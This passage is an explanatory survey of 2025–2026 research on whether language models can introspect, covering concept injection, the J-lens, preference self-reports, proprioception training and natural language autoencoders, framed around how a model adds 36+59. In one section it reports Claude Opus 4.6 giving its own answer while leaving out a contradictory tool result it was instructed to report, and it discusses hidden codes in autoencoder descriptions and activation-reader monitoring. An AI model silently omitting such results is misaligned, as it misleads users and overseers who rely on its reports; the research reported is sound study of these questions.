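Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated concept injection in open-weight models in 2026 and concluded that the models' detection is content-agnostic. The models could detect that something was wrong, but they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept and often made one up.

Lederman and Mahowald also considered how a model could detect an injection without introspection. Injecting the concept of bread changes which words the model predicts, so the ordinary words of the prompt become improbable to it. The model could infer from this mismatch that someone has interfered. According to Macar and colleagues' account of the results, this explains some of the behaviour but not all of it.

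The objection about naming doesn't directly apply to Lindsey's 20 per cent, because those trials count only if the model names the right concept. But naming is easier to explain than detection. Once a vector for bread is in the residual stream, the model will tend to say "bread" when the sentence needs a noun, as in the "love" example. Lindsey makes the same point, and considers detection more interesting for that reason.

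### Access to the state and thoughts about the state

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection in a strong sense must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could get the answer from the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as that one of them is abnormal.

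They give an example of a simple program that would meet some of the conditions but not others. It prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. The program would have privileged access and could be very accurate, but it wouldn't be monitoring its state in any interesting sense. Every computation in a language model uses hidden states, so using them isn't enough to count as monitoring.

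Some earlier evidence does not show that models have privileged access to their internal states. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* computes labels from a model's activations while it reads sentences, shows the model some sentences with their labels, and asks it to label new ones. Models can do this better than chance. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words' input vectors, before any layer had processed them, and these classifiers matched or beat the models. When the researchers constructed activation-based labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell nearly to that of always guessing the more common label.

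Passing a concept injection test requires privileged access, because the injection changes the model's activations but not the text. Singh and colleagues object that the test compares only normal and altered runs. "Someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are therefore true in exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of the two the model detects.

They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it, but the activations are not directly changed. When the only options were an injected thought and no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often chose the injected thought. The models also failed when they could choose a third option, manipulation through the text, so their errors weren't only due to the prompt planting a thought of sorts. Llama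 performed near chance and mostly chose the option for changed activations, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to irregularity in general. They don't claim to have shown that models can't introspect, and they could not test the Claude models. They point out that a system could represent its own states without knowing where a change came from. A model could therefore fail their test and still be able to introspect, and passing the test would not prove second-order computation.

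### Finding the position of a change

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply to this criticism with a different task and an argument about definitions. Their prompt lists ten labelled tokens. They inject a concept at one of the ten or do nothing, and the model has to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". They score only the first token of the model's reply, so earlier text in the reply can't influence the answer.

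| Model | Correct position, with an injection | Correct "none", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Choosing a position at random would be correct 10 per cent of the time. These models are small, but the conditions were favourable. Zou and colleagues picked the layer and strength that worked best for each model, kept the 300 concepts it located most accurately, and then tested it on a separate group of those concepts. Individual results also differed widely from the averages. With digits as labels in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of clean runs, so it usually claimed a change even when there was none.

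In each model, changing the outputs of some attention heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call gate heads, affects whether the model reports a position at all. One or two router heads in a later layer affect which position it names. When the gate heads received values from an injection at one token and the router heads received values from an injection at a second token, the model usually named the second token's position.

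Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head was critical in Gemma3-27B and that an MLP layer mattered most. The studies used different tasks, and Zou and colleagues selected heads in groups, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. But the difference suggests that there may be several circuits for reporting disturbances, with no general ability behind them. Lindsey suspects the same, partly because his experiments on injected thoughts and on unintended words worked best at different layers.

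Zou and colleagues say that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. They count it as introspective access if the change is internal and the model's report depends on that change without simply translating it into words. When the researchers put the concept's word in the list and injected nothing, the models mostly failed to point to it, so the reports are not just reactions to the concept being somewhere in the prompt. This result is relevant to the gaslight condition, although a word in a list is a much milder intervention than an instruction to be obsessed.

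Much of the remaining dispute is about what "introspection" should mean. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states, and they cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step. The gates and evidence carriers described in that work are far more elaborate than a program that checks the length of a vector, but it isn't obvious that they are a different kind of mechanism.

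### A test that found no detection

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to report internal changes. He gave them ordinary benchmark questions, including arithmetic word problems, and altered part of the computation, for example by switching off an attention head or adding noise to the residual stream. He then asked the models whether anything had changed, where, and what kind of change it was.

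Ferrara planned to compare the answers with three controls. The first was a set of sham runs, in which nothing was changed. The second was a random change that disturbed the model about as much as the real one, to test whether the model noticed only general damage. The third was an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the visible text. He fully matched the random changes to the real ones for only one model, but this matters little here because the models already failed to distinguish real changes from shams.

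He measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. The two models he checked did contain the information. A probe distinguished altered runs from shams with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one and 75 per cent in the other, and a version of one model that he trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly.

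Ferrara and Zou and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B, which could often locate an injected concept in Zou and colleagues' tests. So the result can depend heavily on what the researchers change and how they ask. Zou and colleagues injected meaningful concepts, tuned for the best results, and offered a short list of answers. Ferrara made many kinds of change, most of which didn't correspond to a concept.

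The yes-or-no format may also have hidden a weak signal. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer to the detection question in every run that Ferrara could score, so its score had to be 0.5. But it was less confident when he had altered its computation, and its confidence alone gave a score of 0.647. This would happen if the model had a default answer that a weak signal couldn't change, and Macar and colleagues found such a default in Gemma.

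### What these tests ask for

None of these experiments asks a model how it computed an answer. One can see the gap by imagining the same kind of question about 36+59:

| Experiment | What the model has to report | Similar question about the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, injected concept | a disturbance, then a content | Did anything interfere? Which number did it suggest? |
| Lindsey, unintended word | whether a word matches an earlier content | Did you mean to write 95? |
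| Singh and colleagues, three options | where a disturbance came from | Did the prompt or a researcher interfere? |
| Zou and colleagues | the position of a disturbance | Did it happen at the 36 or at the 59? |
| Ferrara | a disturbance, its place and its type | Did anything interfere, where, and with what? |

A model could answer all of these questions correctly and still say that it carried the 1. It could also fail them and have some narrow ability to describe how it adds, although it is hard to see why training would have produced that ability.

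To test whether a model can report how it reached an answer, researchers would need pairs of cases in which it reaches the same answer by different methods and the visible text doesn't show which method it used. They could then check whether its explanation changes with the method. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, come closer to such a test by comparing the components a model uses to make choices with those it uses to describe its preferences, but they train the model on the choices first.

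### Representations a model is ready to put into words

Another approach asks which parts of a model's activity can be reported at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method for this, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The study mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some experiments on other Claude models.

The method asks how a small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t would affect the last layer, at that position or a later one:

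J(l) = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

J(l) is averaged over a thousand varied prompts. Multiplying a vector from layer l by J(l), and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into token scores, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. A high score means the vector would tend to make the model say that word sooner or later across many contexts. Averaging is important because a vector could lead to a word in one context for many reasons.

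Only about two dozen words are strongly active in this sense at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that such a small set of words can make up. It accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in the residual stream. They compare it to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the human brain run without our awareness, and that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

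In one test, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens before the model wrote it, and when the researchers replaced it internally with "rugby", the model said rugby. They then split each vector made with Lindsey's method into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Replacing only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, although this part contains just 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. Replacing the rest did so in 5 per cent of trials.

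The model can report what is in its J-space partly because the researchers defined that space using directions that make the model say words. More surprisingly, the model also reasons with these directions. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model has "spider" in its J-space without writing it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" there changes the answer from 8 to 6.

The J-space is also relevant to Lindsey's experiment. The researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, and injected a word's J-lens vector into the user's message. The model then named that word in most trials. Injecting the part of a concept vector outside the J-space had little effect, even at several times the strength. Whether the model can report a concept therefore seems to depend heavily on where in its activity the concept is represented.

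### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Much of what a model does does not use the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and internally replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

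An experiment with line lengths is closer to arithmetic. To continue a text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters are in a line. While the model did this, no numbers appeared in its J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model had the count in both cases, but the count entered the J-space only when the model was asked for it.

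Gurnee and colleagues use "automatic" to describe tasks that run without the J-space, such as simple continuation and one-step recall of facts. They acknowledge that one can't always predict which tasks these are.

When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21, then 42 and finally 49 reached the top of the J-lens list at successively later depths, in the order the calculation requires. Separate interventions confirmed that these depths matter for the answer. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, and "nine" appeared in the J-lens before "seven".

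These readings show that Opus 4.5 had 21 before 42, but not whether it added 4 and 17 by carrying, by combining an estimate with a last digit, or in some other way. Numbers are also difficult for the method. In another experiment, where the model had to use the same word in several different tasks, swapping number words worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small whole numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens doesn't capture how it represents them.

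### What this would predict for 36+59

These results suggest that a model would probably not report how it adds two small numbers. Claude solves 36+59 in a single pass without needing to say or reuse an intermediate result, so the sum seems more like the line breaks than the longer calculation. If so, "_6 + _9" and "near 92" could operate outside the J-space, and a later explanation would have to rely mostly on the visible text. This inference is based on other tasks and newer models, and the J-space results for one-step addition might differ.

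The features of the sum also differ in how easily they could enter the J-space. The estimate might appear as a group of neighbouring numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model silently count a line of 40 characters, "forty" appeared with 39, 41 and 43. The lookup feature is less likely to appear, because no single word means "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", and the basic J-lens detects only single tokens. Its absence there wouldn't prove that the model can't report it.

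A suitable question might bring some of this information into the J-space, as it did with line lengths, but the timing of the question could matter. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked about the grammar of a passage before the model read it, and words such as "adjective" appeared while it was reading. Claude was asked about its method only after it had finished the sum, so it would have had to retrieve the relevant features.

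Researchers could test this by telling a model, before it does a sum, that they will ask how it got the answer. They would then compare the J-lens readings at the equals sign with and without this warning. If words for estimating or rounding appeared only with the warning, researchers would still have to check that those words reflect the calculation. The model might just as well prepare the familiar explanation in advance, in which case the lens would show "carry".

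## Training models, and separate readers, to describe the computation

Most of the introspection experiments tested abilities that nobody had trained the models to have. A model might describe its own workings badly just because training never rewarded accurate descriptions. To get better descriptions, researchers can try training the model on correct reports about itself, or training a second model to describe the first one's activations in words. Either way, they need to know what a correct description would be, which is hard to determine for a process inside a network.

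### Reporting preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this difficulty by giving models preferences that they had generated at random. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary customers. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo, and always had to choose between two that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The right choice was the option with the higher score,

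score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each x is the value of an attribute and each w is a random weight between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weights were −40 for floor area and 80 for ceiling height, he would tend to choose small condos with high ceilings. The models saw 50 choices for each customer but never the weights.

The researchers then had each model make 5,000 new choices and used these to estimate the weights it had learned. The estimates correlated closely with the intended weights, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. For versions without this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the models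 can't have guessed the weights from common sense.

Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the customers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation reported for people on such tasks is about 0.80, according to Plunkett and colleagues.

The training also helped with 100 new customers whose preferences the researchers had not set. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret because common sense is useful again. A model can use general knowledge about people both to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to say what he would care about.

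Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Training a model to choose high ceilings may also make it more likely to say that ceilings matter, without the model introspecting. Singh and colleagues describe this possibility as stored self-knowledge, as opposed to real-time monitoring.

### Why a sum is harder to report

Training has stored a preference for high ceilings in the network's connections. The preference is the same in every choice, and the model can report it in a conversation where it hasn't made any choices. By contrast, when Claude added 36 and 59, it combined "near 92" and "ends in 5", which were active in one particular forward pass. An introspective report about that sum would have to depend on those intermediate results.

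Part of a model's method for adding stays the same from one sum to the next. If Claude usually combines an estimate with a last digit, it could learn that as a fact about itself, as people do, and report it. But it would then give the same description for every sum, including any it had solved another way.

Researchers can work out the weights behind a model's preferences from enough of its choices, without examining its internals, so they know which descriptions of those weights are correct. Correct sums don't reveal how a model adds, though its mistakes give some clues. To write accurate training examples about addition, researchers would first have to trace the computation inside the model.

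A model may be able to discover a preference by imagining two condos and seeing which one it would pick. But if it imagines adding 36 and 59, it only gets 95 again, which doesn't show how it did the addition.

### Answers from interpretability experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about a model's internals. They took the correct answers from the kinds of tools and experiments that researchers use to study models from outside:

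| Question | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What activates this feature? | "city names", for a feature active on Tokyo and Paris | published feature descriptions |
| What happens if one activation changes? | put an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" | make the change and record the output |
| What happens if part of the text is missing? | remove "Hint: B" from a question | run the model again without it |

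The researchers wanted to know whether a model explains itself better than another model can. They trained several models, including a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B. To present a feature, they inserted its vector where the vector for a word would normally enter the explaining model. If the two models used vectors of different lengths, they also trained a conversion from one length to the other.

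They tested the explanations on features the models hadn't seen in training, with another language model judging how well each description matched the published one. They also tested whole residual-stream vectors, where the score measures how well a description predicts the activity it is supposed to describe. Both scores are out of 100:

| Explaining model | Match with feature descriptions | Prediction from descriptions of whole vectors |
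|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a better conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than Qwen or the 70-billion-parameter Llama explained it, especially on whole vectors. But its close relatives did about as well on the features, and Llama-3-8B also did about as well on whole vectors. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internal vectors, which close relatives also have. Consistent with this, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only 63.9 and 12.6 when the researchers started with a random conversion between the two models' vectors, and did much better when they trained the conversion first.

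Li and colleagues call this privileged access and report similar patterns for the other two questions. This is a looser kind of self-explanation than the term suggests, because they kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it. Training changes the copy, so it ends up describing the model as it was before.

The published feature descriptions used as correct answers are also imperfect. On the held-out features, they predicted activity slightly less well (43.3) than the trained model's own descriptions did (45.1). A model trained on a wrong label, like the first one Ameisen and colleagues gave the "_6 + _9" feature, would learn to repeat the mistake.

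### Reporting states from the same forward pass

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026), the trained model does report on its own current activity. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. Most of the questions concern models whose expert layers each contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A typical question is which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation.

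The text doesn't show which of the 256 experts the router chose, and a random guess would be right once in 256 times, but a program can easily record the choice. Other questions are about how uncertain the model was about its next token, or from which layer onward its top prediction stayed the same. For a sum that comes to 95, the last question would be from which layer onward the top prediction was 95.

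Training on such questions changes the network and therefore the router's choices. If Geiping had recorded all the answers beforehand, many would have become outdated, and the model could only have learned to guess them from the words. He therefore took each correct answer from the same forward pass that he used for training. He also gave less weight to questions that could be answered correctly by looking up the most common answer for each word.

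The models learned to answer most kinds of question, including questions about the top expert, but not questions about its share of the routing weight. When training had changed the correct answer, they mostly gave the new one. After the second stage of training, they could often still report the router's choice when Geiping had altered it artificially, but not when he replaced the top expert with a random one.

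These results suggest that the reports depend on the model's internal state and not only on the visible text. They don't show that the model has direct access to the router's final choice. When two experts were nearly tied, tiny numerical differences could decide which ranked first, and the model could name one of the two but not identify which ranked first. The model may instead infer the likely choice from the same information the router uses.

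Training can connect activity inside a forward pass to words about that activity, which matters for Claude's explanation of its sum. But the router's choice is a single number that a program can read, while researchers have to find and interpret the several steps in a method of adding.

### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate reader for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents such a method. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is a vector from a model's residual stream, and the code is a few short paragraphs of English.

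The method uses two altered copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and take its residual-stream vector, h, at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, gets a prompt that asks for a description. One position in the prompt contains h instead of the vector for a word. The verbalizer then writes its description without seeing the original text.
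3. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description and produces a vector, ĥ, which should resemble h.
4. Training reduces the squared distance between the two vectors, ‖h − ĥ‖². It adjusts the reconstructor directly, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small distance.

Nobody has to supply a correct description, because the original vector serves as the answer key. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

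FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean vector)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't measure readability, so the verbalizer could in principle write gibberish that only the reconstructor can decode. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

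The descriptions nevertheless contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Reconstruction improved during training, but false claims did not become rarer.

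Readers can check such claims against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model was doing this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to find hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

### The answer Opus 4.6 kept

The researchers did this in one case that involves arithmetic. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different result, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

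According to the verbalizer's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that answer. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

They then computed an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its final answer, it attended to both its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own. The graph therefore supports the account of where the 491 came from, but it doesn't show whether "deception" was the right word for what the model represented at the end.

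This case is an advance on Claude's explanation of 36+59 because the descriptions revealed something about the source of the answer that the model's reply left out, and a separate method gave a consistent result. But they don't show how Opus 4.6 calculated 491. It could have reached the same early answer by combining an estimate with a last digit, by carrying, or by some other method.

One could apply the autoencoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku to the equals sign in "calc: 36+59=", but no one seems to have published such a result. A description that included a number near 92 and another ending in 5 would match the circuit. A description of carrying a 1 would be hard to interpret, because the verbalizer started as a copy of Haiku and may have learned the school explanation from the same training text.

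### Reading multiplication in Qwen

Anthropic also released autoencoders for several open models. In an informal online post, one experimenter used the one for Qwen2.5-7B to find out how the model multiplies. It reads layer 20. Qwen writes 168, the product of 7 and 24, one digit at a time, so there is a separate description for each digit. Each of them contained a different multiplication problem:

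| Digit Qwen was about to write | Problem in the description |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 12 = 108 |
| 6 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 8 | 12 × 14 = 168 |

In 90.5 per cent of the cases tested, the result in the description had the digit Qwen was about to write in the right place, compared with about 15 per cent for shuffled pairs. For example, the second digit of 16 is the 6 that Qwen was about to write. Qwen seems to multiply by finding a similar problem for each digit, but the descriptions often gave the wrong results for those problems, and the verbalizer, as a copy of Qwen, can do some arithmetic itself.

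In the first of two tests, the experimenter changed every 6 in a description to a 7, turned the description back into a vector and put that vector into Qwen. Qwen wrote the intended digit in only about 5 per cent of cases, and strengthening the intervention tended to break its output.

The second test used problems that Qwen got wrong. For 88 of 137 wrong digits, the description pointed to the wrong digit that Qwen was about to write, and it pointed to the correct one only once. A verbalizer that recovered the problem and solved it correctly would have pointed to the correct digits. However, the verbalizer could still have recovered the problem and made the same mistakes as Qwen when solving it.

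A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied with a patching experiment, which replaced Qwen's activations with ones typical of a different answer and checked whether Qwen then gave that answer. At layer 20 it hardly ever did. The effect appeared between layers 22 and 24, and was complete by layer 24. The autoencoder therefore seems to read Qwen's activations before the answer is in a form that later layers can use, which could explain why editing the description at layer 20 had so little effect.

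It also makes the 90.5 per cent a less convincing measure of what Qwen had already worked out. A probe trained at layer 20 got the next digit right only 50.8 per cent of the time, though the right digit was among its top three guesses 90 per cent of the time. The verbalizer may have completed part of the calculation itself. Even the probe might have done some of the calculation, since it was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20, and Qwen had probably not started multiplying by layer 5.

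The post describes about a week's work by one person, on one small model and one layer, and nobody seems to have repeated it. The numbers and the shuffled comparison make it more useful than a few striking examples, though a problem with the choice of layer soon came up in the discussion. The results are reasonable evidence that the descriptions contain information about the next digit, but not that Qwen solves substitute problems, and the experimenter remained unsure how Qwen multiplies.

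A similar informal test on competition problems shows why edited descriptions need controls. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer to one problem, and the description suggested that it had confused the question with one about a special kind of number. When the testers corrected the description and used the correction to steer the model, it gave the right answer. But the corresponding steering vector from a different problem also corrected Gemma in 17 per cent of cases, so an unrelated change may sometimes be enough to move the model off a wrong answer.

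Activation oracles, which are readers that take a model's activations and answer questions about them, have had trouble with arithmetic too. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports a test where an oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which describes the same test, the model wrote no reasoning first, so the oracle had no written steps to paraphrase.

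### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a description is a true explanation. To rebuild a vector, the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify it, which a description can provide without correctly explaining what the vector does in the model.

Suppose a verbalizer wrote this about Claude at the equals sign: "The numbers are 36 and 59, and the model is carrying a 1 to get 95." The two addends and the answer might be enough to identify the vector, in which case the part about carrying could be false without lowering the score. Replacing it with a true statement about an estimate would raise the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction closer to the original vector.

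An intervention could distinguish between the two descriptions, much as suppressing "_6 + _9" gave evidence against carrying. In Šekrst and Geld's terms, it would test whether a description is faithful to what the state does, whereas reconstruction tests whether the description is sufficient to recover the state.

The original paper on the method tested whether the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims made the reconstruction worse on average than deleting false ones, and false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that they would expect this result if only closeness to the vector mattered, since true claims about a text are usually the closest. They also point out that the deleted claims were all about the text, not the model's reasoning.

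Their argument about the score is convincing, but it doesn't show that most explanations are false. It is strongest in the idealised case where the explanatory words add nothing to the reconstruction. In practice, such words can matter. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activity, the resulting vectors changed which numbers the model chose. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but think it shows only that the words point to a state that affects the choice. That state could be a belief about rewards or something simpler, such as a representation of the instructions.

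For a sum, a further limit is that a vector from one layer shows only one stage of the computation. By the time Claude represents a number ending in 5, the lookup of 6 and 9 has already happened, and later layers determine how the 5 combines with the estimate. Even a completely accurate description of the vector could leave out the method.

Early evidence fits the distinction between identifying and explaining. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar system by Chalnev. The system's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but the paper also reports that simple probes classified the same activations better than the system did. Chalnev took the 95.7 per cent figure mainly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

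*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses stricter tests. It scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained with the verbalizer, which may have learned to rely on the verbalizer's habits. It also evaluates each claim separately. However, it tests only whether a claim is true of the activation and based on it, not whether the claim correctly describes what the model goes on to compute.

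### Better reconstruction and worse explanations of maths

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how training affects descriptions of mathematical reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B answer problems without writing out any steps, and applied autoencoders just before the answer. A language model then judged whether any of five descriptions mentioned a plausible method, such as a particular formula.

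The descriptions improved on this measure during the first 100 rounds of training, then got worse even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about the method may not help much in rebuilding the vector, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with information that helps more. Šekrst and Geld describe this gap between reconstruction and explanation, although here it appeared only after both had improved together.

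The measure doesn't show whether Qwen used the method described. The judge saw the problem, Qwen's answer and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the method was plausible, so Claude's account of carrying would easily pass.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding the verbalizer directly for true claims. A judge compared its claims with the original text and with possible continuations, and the share of accurate claims about the text rose substantially. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they used it only at the end. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the reward does not train the verbalizer to describe the model's reasoning correctly.

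Another kind of test avoids this problem by checking what an explanation predicts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) collects claims that a specific edit to a prompt would change how often a model behaves in a certain way. It counts a claim as true if the edit changed that frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15. According to Bazzani and Mossing's summary, natural language autoencoders predicted the effects of edits no better than a method that saw only the conversation. Bazzani and Mossing think single activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

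### An answer key for addition

No published study seems to have trained a model to report how it adds and checked the reports against a known circuit, though there could be a small or very recent one. Geiping compares earlier studies that trained models to report on themselves, and describes none of them as covering the steps of a sum.

The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B could both be used to supply correct reports for training. But the obvious examples would be too easy to imitate. A correct report on 36+59 would mention a rough estimate and a last digit of 5. After a few such examples, a model could replace "carried the 1" with a more accurate stock phrase, written from the visible numbers alone. It would keep writing such reports even if it had started to carry.

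To prevent this, researchers could suppress one path on some runs and reward the model only if its report matched the computation on that run. They would also have to check that the training hadn't changed how the model adds. Geiping could update his answer key at every step because a program reads the answers directly, but researchers still group and label the features of an attribution graph by hand, so they can't recompute a graph thousands of times during training.

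Questions about the effects of interventions, like those Li and colleagues used, would be more practical because a program can carry out an intervention and record the answer. One could ask Claude what it would answer for 36+59 with "ends in 6" suppressed. The correct reply is 98, which a model could not get by reciting the carry method. If a model learned to predict such answers for new sums, researchers could train other models on the same examples to test whether it predicts its own answers better than they do.
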